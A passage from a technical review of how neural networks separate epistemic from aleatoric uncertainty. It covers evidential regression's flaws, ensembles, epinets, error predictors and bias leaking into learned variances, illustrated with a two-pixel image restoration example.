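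Far more flexible networks can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of graph neural networks, which make predictions for connected points. The members made very similar predictions despite starting independently. Their epistemic variance was well below their aleatoric variance, whereas Kendall and Gal's epistemic variance was more than five times their aleatoric variance on familiar images. When the inputs changed and the errors grew, ensembling improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

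Osband and colleagues describe an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has never received a reward, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero, even for situations the program has never encountered. Bootstrap sampling doesn't help, because every sample contains only zeros.

They fix this by giving each member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks, and training adjusts the first so that the sum fits the data. Near the training examples, the trainable networks cancel the differences between the random ones. Further away, training does not push them to do this, so the members disagree. For a linear model with normal noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure draws from the exact posterior if the developer also adds fresh noise to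 the targets and penalises large weights appropriately. The proof does not cover deep networks, where the amount of disagreement far from the data depends heavily on how large the developer makes the random networks' outputs.

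## Estimating both from a single trained network

Several methods are meant to estimate both uncertainties with one network, which takes less computation than ensembles or repeated dropout runs. The best known is evidential regression, which adds almost no computation, but the training data do not determine how it divides the variance between the two uncertainties. Other methods avoid this problem by using more information, such as a second target for the same input.

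### Four outputs per pixel

Instead of predicting one mean and one variance, the network of Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, predicts a distribution over means and variances. For each input, it outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define

$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu).$$

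The first part describes which noise variances are plausible, and the second describes which means are plausible for a given noise variance. Together they form the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. The prediction is γ, and the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{E[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

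The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. The average of ν observations with variance σ² has variance σ²/ν, so ν acts as the number of "virtual observations" behind the predicted mean. For the two pixels, with 100 training pairs and a = 1, the correct aleatoric and epistemic variances are 0.5 and 0.01, so ν should be 50. At a = 3, far from most of the training data, ν should be 5.6.

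Each training example has a single target y, so the loss needs a distribution for y. Averaging the normal distribution over all the plausible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution,

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{St}_{2\alpha}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}\right),$$

with its centre at γ and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). The subscript 2α is the number of degrees of freedom, and a smaller number means heavier tails. The full loss is

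$$L = -\ln p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The second term penalises errors more heavily when ν and α are high, which is when the network is confident. The developer chooses the term's strength, λ. Amini and colleagues found that the network was overconfident with λ = 0 and that its uncertainty was inflated when λ was too large.

"Deep Evidential Regression" compares its method with dropout and ensembles, using five samples for each, on nine benchmark datasets. Evidential regression had the best negative log-likelihood, or was statistically tied for it, on all nine, though ensembles were slightly ahead on two. Evidential regression took about 1 millisecond per prediction, while the others took roughly 3 to 4. Its mean predictions were less accurate than dropout's on some datasets. The log-likelihood depends only on the total predictive distribution, so these results don't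 show whether the network divided the variance correctly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Why the data cannot fix the split

The network outputs four numbers, but a Student's t-distribution has only three parameters. The outputs β and ν affect the likelihood only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. With α = 3, all the rows in this table give the same likelihood for every possible target:

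| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The data can determine the total variance, but the epistemic share is 1/(1 + ν), and even unlimited data cannot determine ν. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) pointed out this ambiguity and showed that the penalty resolves it wrongly. Lowering ν while adjusting β to compensate leaves the likelihood unchanged but reduces the penalty, so the loss is lowest at ν = 0, where all the variance is epistemic. Training never reaches that point because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

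In the two-pixel problem, even the best prediction has an average absolute error of 0.56, because the camera has discarded the difference between the pixels. The penalty therefore pushes ν towards zero no matter how many training pairs there are, although the correct ν grows in proportion to their number. Most ill-posed restoration problems have unavoidable errors of this kind. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* also warns that the epistemic output of such methods may not vanish with infinite data.

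Meinert and Lavin propose removing the penalty and fixing the ratio r = 2α/ν for all inputs. The likelihood can then determine the remaining outputs, but the choice of r determines the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the table, r = 6 selects the row with ν = 1, and r = 2 the row with ν = 3. They acknowledge that fixing r loses the overall scale of the two uncertainties, so a developer who needs it has to rescale them afterwards.

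With r fixed, the network infers ν from α, which describes how heavy the tails are. This requires a lot of data, because t-distributions with different tails can look almost the same near the centre, where most of the targets are. The tails are also weak evidence of how much the network has learned. The two pixels are normally distributed, and a t-distribution matches a normal distribution best when α is infinite. The fitted epistemic variance would therefore tend towards zero whether the true value was 0.01 or 0.1.

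### What the epistemic output measures

Despite this flaw, evidential networks often report high epistemic uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) investigated why in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. The epistemic output was large for x outside this range, as Amini and colleagues had found.

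Meinert and colleagues then tracked ν during training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the error, so ν fell fastest where the network had not yet fitted the curve. As the fit improved, ν fell more slowly, and its final value depended mainly on the errors in the first few passes through the data. They concluded that the epistemic output reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. That speed is often related to how well the data cover that part, but the output is not a variance in either the Bayesian or the frequentist sense.

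The aleatoric output was also wrong. It peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with the correct value of 3, so it gave at most about 5% of the true noise variance. The width of the fitted t-distribution was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore suggest using this width as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Their redefinition was less successful on real images. They repeated Amini and colleagues' experiment on estimating distance from a photograph, using more than 27,000 training pairs of indoor scenes. The original epistemic output behaved almost exactly like the width of the t-distribution, and 1/√ν was less helpful for finding pixels with large errors. They also trained an ordinary network to predict a mean and a variance. After longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating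 unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Kendall and Gal, in contrast, had found that a learned variance does not identify unfamiliar images.

Meinert and colleagues could only speculate about the reason. In their other experiments, the fitted width became much larger than the real noise wherever the network fitted badly. A large width can therefore be a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but only if the real aleatoric uncertainty is small. Heavily degraded images don't meet this condition, because much of the width comes from the information lost in the degradation.

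Noise also affects the epistemic output through the penalty. In another experiment, the noise variance was 100 times larger on one side of a narrow spike than on the other, and part of this difference appeared as epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues largely fixed this by dividing each error by the fitted width before applying the penalty. Without this correction, a restoration network could output higher epistemic uncertainty for grass than for sky even if it had learned both equally well.

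*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies a separate training problem. Where the predicted uncertainty is very high, the gradient shrinks to zero, so the network can no longer learn from those examples. The paper adds a loss term to keep the gradient from vanishing. The problem resembles one that Seitzer and colleagues found with learned variances, where poorly fitted regions had too little influence on training.

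### Distributions that nobody can observe

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the training data are a deeper problem than the particular faults of Amini and colleagues' loss, which a different penalty might avoid. A network can learn a distribution of outcomes because the data contain outcomes. It would need a sample of distributions to learn a distribution over them in the same way, but no such sample can exist because each input has only one true p(y|x).

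They studied classification, where a common method has the network assign weights to possible class distributions and averages an ordinary loss over them. For the usual losses, this average is lowest when the network puts all the weight on a single distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads in three quarters of its tosses. The loss is lowest when all the weight is on a 3/4 probability of heads, whether there were 4 tosses or 4,000. He and Cheng's learned σ collapsed for a similar reason, since random variation in a prediction doesn't reduce its expected error.

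The later paper *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) proves that no proper loss exists for classification or regression under certain conditions, which evidential regression meets. A suitable loss would have to be proper, meaning that no other report would have a lower expected loss than the network's actual beliefs. A network that had learned the true distribution exactly should report an infinite ν, but it could reduce its loss by reporting ν = 1. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which influences the answer.

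Testing an epistemic estimate still requires something to compare it with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose using the distribution of predictions that would result from training an ordinary network on many fresh datasets of the same size. For the two pixels, this reference distribution has a variance of about a²/N.

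In a simulated classification problem, they estimated this reference from 100 resampled training sets. The evidential estimates differed substantially from it, especially where there were no data, and changing the penalty's strength by orders of magnitude did not help much. They also trained a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples with different starting weights. Without a penalty, Amini and colleagues' version of the method gave very different parameters from run to run, as expected from the ambiguity in the likelihood.

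Adding a penalty made the runs more consistent. But Jürgens and colleagues show that a common type of penalty, which pulls every prediction towards a fixed, uninformative distribution, acts as an "uncertainty budget". By choosing the penalty's strength, the developer sets the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples, and training only determines how that total is distributed among them.

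### The case for using the ranking

Jürgens and colleagues don't dispute that evidential methods perform well in practice. They point out that detecting out-of-distribution inputs and choosing examples for active learning only require ranking inputs by uncertainty, so a wrong overall scale does no harm. Meinert and colleagues likewise call evidential regression a heuristic that can be highly valuable when high-uncertainty cases are passed to a person. Another advantage is that training requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

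Researchers have used the method widely on this basis. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) cites Soleimany and co-workers' use of it to predict molecular properties, and others have used evidential maps in MRI.

The ranking can help a radiologist find risky pixels, but it may not show why they are risky. The epistemic output equals the predictive variance divided by 1 + ν, so if ν barely changes across an image, the epistemic map is nearly a scaled copy of the aleatoric one. According to a benchmark that Guilhoto and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between the two estimates often exceeds 0.94 in modern evidential, variational and similar methods. When the two maps are this similar, they can't show whether a longer scan or more training data would help.

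### Two targets for one input

A network can separate the two uncertainties if its training data has two independent targets for each input. Johnson and co-workers introduced this idea for classification, and Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend it to regression in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*. Their network predicts a joint distribution for two targets y and y′, drawn independently from p(y|x).

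Suppose the network treats a group of inputs alike, in the sense that it predicts the same distribution for all of them. The true mean m(x) may still differ from one input to another. The two targets for an input share its true mean, but their noise is independent, so within the group

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y, y') = \mathrm{Var}(m(x)).$$

If the network is calibrated, its predicted covariance equals this quantity and therefore measures how much the true mean varies among inputs the network fails to distinguish. The resulting error is epistemic, because a better network could tell the inputs apart.

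For example, the earlier two-pixel network that ignores the camera's average a predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the first pixel of every picture. An ensemble of such networks would make nearly identical predictions, so its epistemic variance would be close to zero. If each training example instead contained two versions of the first pixel, with the same a but independently drawn differences between the pixels, their covariance would be the variance of a, 0.5. The network could learn this covariance, which would show that half of its predicted variance is avoidable.

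Foglia and colleagues obtain the covariance by running the network twice. The first run predicts a distribution for the first target. The second run receives a value drawn from that distribution as an extra input and predicts the second target. If the first value is 1, the network that ignores a should change its second prediction from 0 to 0.5, because a bright first version suggests a bright picture. A network that uses a correctly has no reason to change its prediction. Repeating this with M sampled values gives

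$$\mathrm{Cov}(y,y') \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,\mu(x \mid y_i) - \mu(x)^2 ,$$

where μ(x|yᵢ) is the mean predicted in the second run. The runs can take place in parallel, and Foglia and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on measurements from a wind tunnel and an echo-free room.

The guarantee holds only if the network is calibrated. Suppose a two-pixel network uses *a* but has learned a slope of 1.1 instead of 1. It distinguishes every value of *a*, so the true mean doesn't vary among inputs it treats alike, and the covariance is zero even though all its predictions are off by 10%. The theorem doesn't apply to this network because it is not calibrated. Even if a network is calibrated on ordinary pictures, the guarantee may not hold for out-of-distribution inputs.

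Wind tunnel experiments can be repeated, but restoration datasets seldom contain the pairs this method needs, which are two different originals that produce exactly the same degraded image. Developers usually make each degraded image from one original, and even in a large collection of photographs, no two are likely to match exactly after shrinking or added noise. Photographing a scene twice doesn't help, because it gives two degraded images of one original.

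Using the same target twice doesn't work either. Foglia and colleagues prove that the covariance then equals the total variance, aleatoric plus epistemic. Two noisy readings of the same original cause a similar error. If a well-trained two-pixel network learned from two noisy readings of the first pixel, both readings would contain the same lost difference. The covariance would be 0.5, and the method would label all the aleatoric variance as epistemic.

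### Predicting the excess error

A second network can instead learn to predict the size of the first network's errors. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as the excess risk described earlier, which for squared error is the squared distance between the first network's prediction and the true mean. The second network estimates the expected squared error, which is this squared distance plus the aleatoric variance. Subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric variance leaves the epistemic part. Without that estimate, the predicted error is an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

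Unlike disagreement among networks, the excess error includes bias. In the earlier example of bright pictures with a lamp, the variance among the fitted lines is 0.0016, but the excess squared error is 4. An error predictor can learn to predict this excess if its training data include some pictures with lamps.

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a Gaussian process that was fitted to data from two separate intervals and badly underestimated the uncertainty in the gap between them. They trained an error predictor to predict the actual squared errors from the Gaussian process's variances, which gave more reasonable estimates in the gap. They are mainly interested in systems that keep collecting data, where the main network's errors change each time it is retrained. The error predictor therefore also receives information about the current training set, such as the density of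 training data near the input.

The subtraction is difficult when aleatoric uncertainty dominates, as it often does in restoration. Suppose the two-pixel network has a slope of 1.1. At a = 1 its expected squared error is 0.51, of which 0.5 is aleatoric and 0.01 is epistemic. If the aleatoric estimate is 0.48, the epistemic estimate triples to 0.03, and if it is 0.52, the epistemic estimate is negative. Even with the exact aleatoric variance, a developer would need about 20,000 test pairs near a = 1 to measure the total error with a standard error of 0.005, which is half the epistemic term.

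The aleatoric estimate also has to come from a source other than the variance learned with a Gaussian likelihood. That variance estimates the network's expected squared error, so subtracting it would leave roughly zero even if the network was badly wrong. Two independent targets per input would provide the aleatoric variance, which is half their average squared difference, but restoration datasets seldom have them.

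### An extra input that selects a hypothesis

A single network can also represent many hypotheses if it takes an additional input z, called an epistemic index. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) draws z at random from a fixed distribution and treats each value as a different hypothesis about the true relation. An ensemble is a special case in which z identifies the member. The epistemic uncertainty is how much the output varies with z.

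Their version, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one. It takes z and some of the main network's features as input, and its output is added to the main network's prediction. Part of the epinet is trainable and part has fixed random weights, like the random networks in the previous section. Training the epinet doesn't change the features it receives, so a developer can add one to a network that is already trained. The main network runs once per image, and only the epinet runs again for each z.

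Osband and colleagues judge such models by their joint predictions for several labels. In their example, a network gives equal probabilities to a drawing being labelled a rabbit or a duck. If people disagree about the drawing, one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's. If everyone would give the same label but the network hasn't learned which, the first label determines the second. In that second case, a joint prediction that the two labels will match has a log loss of 0.69 nats, while one that treats them as independent has a loss of 1.39 nats, although both have a loss of 0.69 nats for a single label.

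On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks and had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images. These experiments tested classification, where each image has one label, and do not show how well an epinet would work on restored images with millions of related pixel values.

For regression, Guilhoto and colleagues add a second random input, ε, to represent aleatoric uncertainty. In the two-pixel problem, z would determine the slope and ε would determine the lost difference between the pixels. Varying ε while keeping z fixed would produce different pictures that are plausible under one hypothesis, such as (1.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.7).

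A network given inputs z and ε won't necessarily use them this way. If both are standard normal, the formulas y₁ = a + 0.71z and y₁ = a + 0.71ε give the same distribution for the first pixel of a single picture. A loss based only on that distribution can't distinguish them, just as it can't determine ν in evidential regression. Computing the loss separately for each z and then averaging solves this, because every hypothesis then has to fit the training data by itself. With z fixed, the first formula adds the same 0.71z to the first pixel of every picture, so it can't account for errors that vary between pictures.

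Guilhoto and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the output and z approaches zero as the training data grow, provided the model can represent the true distribution and its parameters converge to the right values. For an out-of-distribution input, they say only that the mutual information can remain large. In their experiments, z was the index of a network in an ensemble, and each network predicted a mixture of normal distributions, so they still had to train several networks.

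## How errors in one estimate end up in the other

A network learns to predict variance from its residuals. A residual can be large because the target is noisy or because the prediction is wrong, and the loss does not distinguish the two cases. An avoidable error can therefore end up in the aleatoric estimate. If every network in an ensemble makes the same error, their disagreement does not reveal it.

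### Prediction error that looks like noise

For a fixed prediction μ, the likelihood loss is lowest when the variance equals the expected squared residual. If m is the true mean E[y|x], the residual is (y − m) + (m − μ), and its expected square is

$$E[(y-\mu)^2 \mid x] = E[(y-m)^2 \mid x] + 2(m-\mu)\,E[y-m \mid x] + (m-\mu)^2 .$$

The middle term is zero because y averages m. The best variance is therefore

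$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (m-\mu)^2 ,$$

the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this result and concluded that the usual method greatly overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman repeat it in their main text with the noisy target in place of the clean one, which counts the noise twice. For a perfect two-pixel network, that version would give a learned variance of 1 instead of 0.5. Their appendix has the correct formula.

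Regularisation can cause such an error. Developers often penalise large weights so that a network doesn't fit chance patterns in its training data. Suppose the developer of the two-pixel network adds 0.5w² to the average squared error, which is 0.5 + 0.5(w − 1)². The sum is lowest at w = 0.5, half the correct slope. When a = 1, the network predicts 0.5 although the true mean is 1, so the learned variance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. When a = 3, the learned variance is 2.75. The true variance is 0.5 for every a, so the uncertainty map shows heteroscedastic noise that doesn't exist.

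A deep ensemble still gives an epistemic variance of zero, because every member learns the halved slope. With 100 training pairs, a bootstrap ensemble gives about 0.004 at a = 1, down from 0.01 without the penalty, although the squared error is now 0.25. Exact Bayesian inference would give 0.005, which is also too low, because for 100 pairs this penalty is equivalent to a prior that puts the slope within about 0.1 of zero.

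More data would not expose the mistake, because the penalty applies to the average loss and the slope stays at 0.5 however many pairs there are. Changing the penalty would expose it, because real noise does not depend on the penalty. Halving the penalty raises the slope to two thirds and lowers the learned variance at a = 1 to 0.61. The mistake cannot be detected from the total, since 0.75 is the correct expected squared error of this network. Someone who needs only the total can use it safely, but someone who reads it as aleatoric will ask for a better camera instead of weakening the penalty.

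### Which residuals the variance is fitted to

The formula assumes fresh targets that the mean network did not train on. Residuals on the training pairs are smaller. For the earlier network with 50 coefficients, they give a variance of 0.25, while fresh pairs give 1.0.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and Jensen, 2026) avoids the low figure by training the network first, then fitting the variance to its intermediate layers on held-out data. The mean stays as accurate as before, and the variances are competitive with those from joint training. But in the 50-coefficient example, the variance of 1.0 learned this way already includes 0.5 of avoidable error. Adding a correct epistemic variance of 0.5 counts that error twice and gives a total of 1.5.

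Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the prediction error from the noise estimate. Their method gives every training example its own noise value, requires these values to have mean 0 and variance 1, and learns a scale for them along with the rest of the variance. For noise of constant variance, they show that the learned scale still includes the variance of the prediction errors across the data, but no longer the square of their average. This helps if a network makes every pixel too dark by the same amount, but not with the two-pixel network with the halved slope, because its errors of 0.5a average zero over all pictures. For noise that varies, they apply the requirement separately within segments of the training data. This would remove most of the shared error if each segment contained only pictures with nearly the same a, but such groups are hard to find among large images.

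### Five sources of error

Jiménez and colleagues argue that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty leave out most of what the term should cover. They distinguish five sources:

- Approximation error arises when the model family does not contain the true relation, like the straight lines that could not allow for a lamp in bright pictures.
- Estimation bias is the systematic error that finite data and regularisation add even when the family contains the right function, as with the halved slope.
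- Data uncertainty is the variation that would come from collecting a different training set.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation that comes from random starting weights and the order of the examples.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from a difference between the training data and the data on which people use the network.

Distributional uncertainty aside, these sources add up in the expected squared error of a trained network f, averaged over training sets D and seeds γ:

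$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E_D[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f)]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D(E_\gamma[f])}_{\text{data}} ,$$

where f̄ is the average prediction over all training sets and seeds. The bias term covers both approximation error and estimation bias. Nobody can calculate it from the networks alone, because it depends on the unknown true mean m. Regularisation lowers the last two terms and raises the bias, so an estimate based on disagreement can fall while the actual error grows.

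To show this, Jiménez and colleagues used a problem with a known answer. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the targets are

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise with variance } x^4 .$$

The sine completes more than seven cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth further right, where the noise is strong. Only about 18% of the inputs fall on the left, so a training set of 100 has little more than two points per cycle there. A good method should therefore report mainly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mainly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

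An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the oscillations on the left. Its members predicted a large noise variance there and made similar predictions of the curve, so the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate too low. With 500 training points, the ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.10. The square of this deviation, 0.01, is more than twice the average epistemic variance of 0.004. With more data, the aleatoric estimates improved on the right but stayed too high on the left, even as the epistemic estimates fell.

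### Varying the seed and varying the data

Jiménez and colleagues used simulation to build a reference for the variance terms. They drew 20 training sets from the known formula and trained a network from each of ten seeds on every set, for a total of 200 networks. They separated the effects of seeds and data much as Jain and Bates did for classification.

They repeated the comparison on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, where the networks predicted the logarithm of each trip's duration. Because they could not generate new trips from a formula, they divided the data into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each. The table gives the average epistemic variance from the reference and from each method.

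| Method | Sine curve, 100 points | Sine curve, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

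For the taxi trips, the seeds contributed 0.0096 to the reference variance and the data contributed 0.0033. The deep ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 is close to the seeds' contribution. Its estimate was below the full reference variance for about 80% of the test trips according to the paper's text, or 70% according to a figure caption. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles measure procedural uncertainty and miss data uncertainty.

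The deep ensemble leaves out data uncertainty, but that doesn't explain the whole gap for the sine curve. Seeds caused more variation than data at almost every point there too, so an ensemble that captured all the variation from seeds should have reached at least half the reference variance. The deep ensemble reached about a third with 500 data points and a sixth with 100. The bootstrap ensemble is also puzzling because its members disagreed no more than the deep ensemble's, even though they trained on different samples.

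The taxi result agrees with that of Jain and Bates, who stressed the larger part of the variation, which deep ensembles capture, while Jiménez and colleagues stress the part that ensembles miss. Which view is more useful depends on whether the prediction comes from a single network or from the average of several. Averaging ten networks divides the variance due to seeds by ten but does not reduce the rest, as *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) also shows. By the taxi figures, the averaged prediction would have a variance of 0.0096/10 + 0.0033, or about 0.0043. The ensemble's disagreement of 0.0083 is therefore too low for a single network and nearly twice the variance of the averaged prediction, before counting any bias.

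The taxi data provide weaker evidence about bias. The true noise is unknown, so Jiménez and colleagues used the variance learned by five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips as the benchmark. The ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave almost the same average variance, 0.1222 compared with 0.1218, though the gap was larger where its predictions were worse. But the benchmark includes any error that the networks still make with all the data, so the comparison can't detect bias that more data doesn't remove.

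For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend combining several methods and checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. They also recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This is sensible for a deep ensemble whose members may share a bias, but other methods can overestimate the uncertainty. With 100 points on the sine curve, the Laplace approximation gave a variance of 4.2, although its predictions deviated from the true curve by only 0.13 on average. A likely reason is that its noise level was set to 2, when the true standard deviation of the noise never exceeds 1.

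### When the two estimates rise and fall together

Researchers noticed that the two estimates influence each other before they agreed on why. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) extended Kendall and Gal's split from dropout to ensembles and other methods. They tested it on a wave whose noise grew with the input, training on inputs from 0 to 10 and testing up to 15. Beyond 10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate stayed constant although the real noise kept growing. Seitzer and colleagues' weighted likelihood was meant to improve the mean and the learned variance, but switching to it from the ordinary likelihood also raised the ensemble's epistemic estimate beyond 10.

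They called this interaction unexpected because aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on the model. That is correct for the true variance, but the learned variance depends on the model's errors. Outside the training range, it is also extrapolated, with no residuals to correct it. When they used Flipout, a form of variational inference, to classify facial expressions, it assigned all the uncertainty to the aleatoric part, even though its predictions were less accurate than those of the other methods.

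Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh measured how strongly aleatoric and epistemic estimates correlate in image classification (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024). For twelve methods on ImageNet, they used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty of each prediction into the two parts, then ranked the images by each part. The rank correlation was 0.78 to 0.99 for every method, where 1 means identical rankings. They concluded that no existing formula separates the two uncertainties in practice.

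Classification makes a high correlation more likely. If the average prediction gives one class a probability near 1, the total entropy is small, so both its parts must be small. A regression network outputs its mean and variance separately and has no such limit, so these figures don't apply directly to image restoration.

Some correlation is also correct. For a line through zero, fitted by least squares to inputs aᵢ with noise variance v, the variance of the prediction at a is

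$$\frac{v\,a^2}{\sum_i a_i^2} .$$

The epistemic variance is proportional to the aleatoric variance v, because noisier targets determine the slope less precisely. Suppose a developer fits one two-pixel model to 100 pairs from grass, where neighbouring pixels are independent, and another to 100 pairs from sky, where they have a correlation of 0.9. At a = 1, the aleatoric variance is 0.5 for grass and 0.05 for sky, and the epistemic variance is 0.01 for grass and 0.0005 for sky. Maps of the two variances would both correctly be bright over grass and dark over sky.

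Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation is inevitable, since ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones and networks learn the ambiguous ones less well. They compared epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and put the inevitable correlation at 0.45 at most. However, for nearly all the methods, even the best estimates of aleatoric uncertainty scored only 0.37 to 0.46 against the same annotators' labels. The 0.45 limit could therefore reflect the limits of those labels, and the true correlation might be stronger.

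Better evidence comes from two estimates that they found had a correlation of only 0.15. One measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and the other is the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. This shows that nearly identical rankings aren't inevitable with this data. But the correlation alone doesn't prove that a split is correct or that it has failed.

### Noisy data or too little data

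If epistemic uncertainty is partly a consequence of noise, it can have two remedies. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, tell them apart by calculating the variance of a prediction twice. The "Ho" estimate uses the formula above with one noise variance for the whole dataset, so it is high only where training data are scarce. The "HeC3" estimate leaves out each training example in turn and adds up the squared changes in the prediction. For the line through zero it is

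$$\frac{a^2 \sum_i a_i^2\, u_i^2}{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2} ,$$

where uᵢ is the error on example i when the line is fitted without it. The two estimates are about equal if the errors have a similar size everywhere. If the errors are larger near the test input, HeC3 is higher. Nodet and George apply the same formulas to deep networks by replacing the inputs with the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, as in the Laplace approximation.

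They tested this on small pictures of digits and clothes. In each training set, they gave one kind of picture random labels and removed another. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho ranked a picture of the randomly labelled kind above one from the rest of the test set with probability 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothes, where guessing would give 0.5. The missing kind was harder to find, and Ho scored only 0.80 for digits and 0.69 for clothes.

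Nodet and George then retrained the networks. High HeC3 with low Ho predicted well which wrong answers would be corrected by cleaning the labels, with scores of 0.91 and 0.94. Predicting which answers would be corrected by additional data was harder, and no score exceeded 0.81. These are classification tasks with artificial faults, but the calculation was derived for regression and needs only one trained network. The calculation covers the variance of the prediction but not the bias, so it would not find the halved slope.

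### Training the mean and the variance in turn

In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2025) propose training three networks in sequence to separate the uncertainties. The first learns the mean, and the second learns the variance with that mean held fixed. The third is a Bayesian network that treats this variance as known, learns a new mean, and supplies the epistemic variance. The last two steps can be repeated with the new residuals, and in their experiments the results settled after two rounds.

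The variance network uses a different loss. If a residual is normally distributed with mean zero, its square follows a gamma distribution whose mean is the residual's variance. The network outputs the two parameters of this distribution and is trained to maximize the likelihood of the squared residuals, which avoids the very uneven gradients of the Gaussian likelihood. However, the mean of the fitted distribution is still the expected squared residual.

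With cooperative training, errors in the mean still increase the learned variance. Yi and Bessa prove that the learned variance equals the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean, and state that this also holds for their own method. The benefit has to come from a more accurate mean. Jiménez and colleagues make the same point about other changes to training, such as Seitzer and colleagues' weighting or a warm-up period that trains only the mean.

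In the two-pixel problem, whether the sequence works depends on the strength of the Bayesian network's prior. Suppose the first network has the halved slope, so the variance network learns 0.5 + 0.25a². If the Bayesian network has a weak prior, with variance 1 for the slope, then 100 pairs bring the slope to 0.98, and the next learned variance is almost exactly 0.5. If its prior is as strong as the original penalty, both estimates get worse. The inflated variance gives the data less weight relative to the prior, so the slope falls to 0.39 and the learned variance at a = 1 rises to 0.88. After further rounds, they reach about 0.34 and 0.94.

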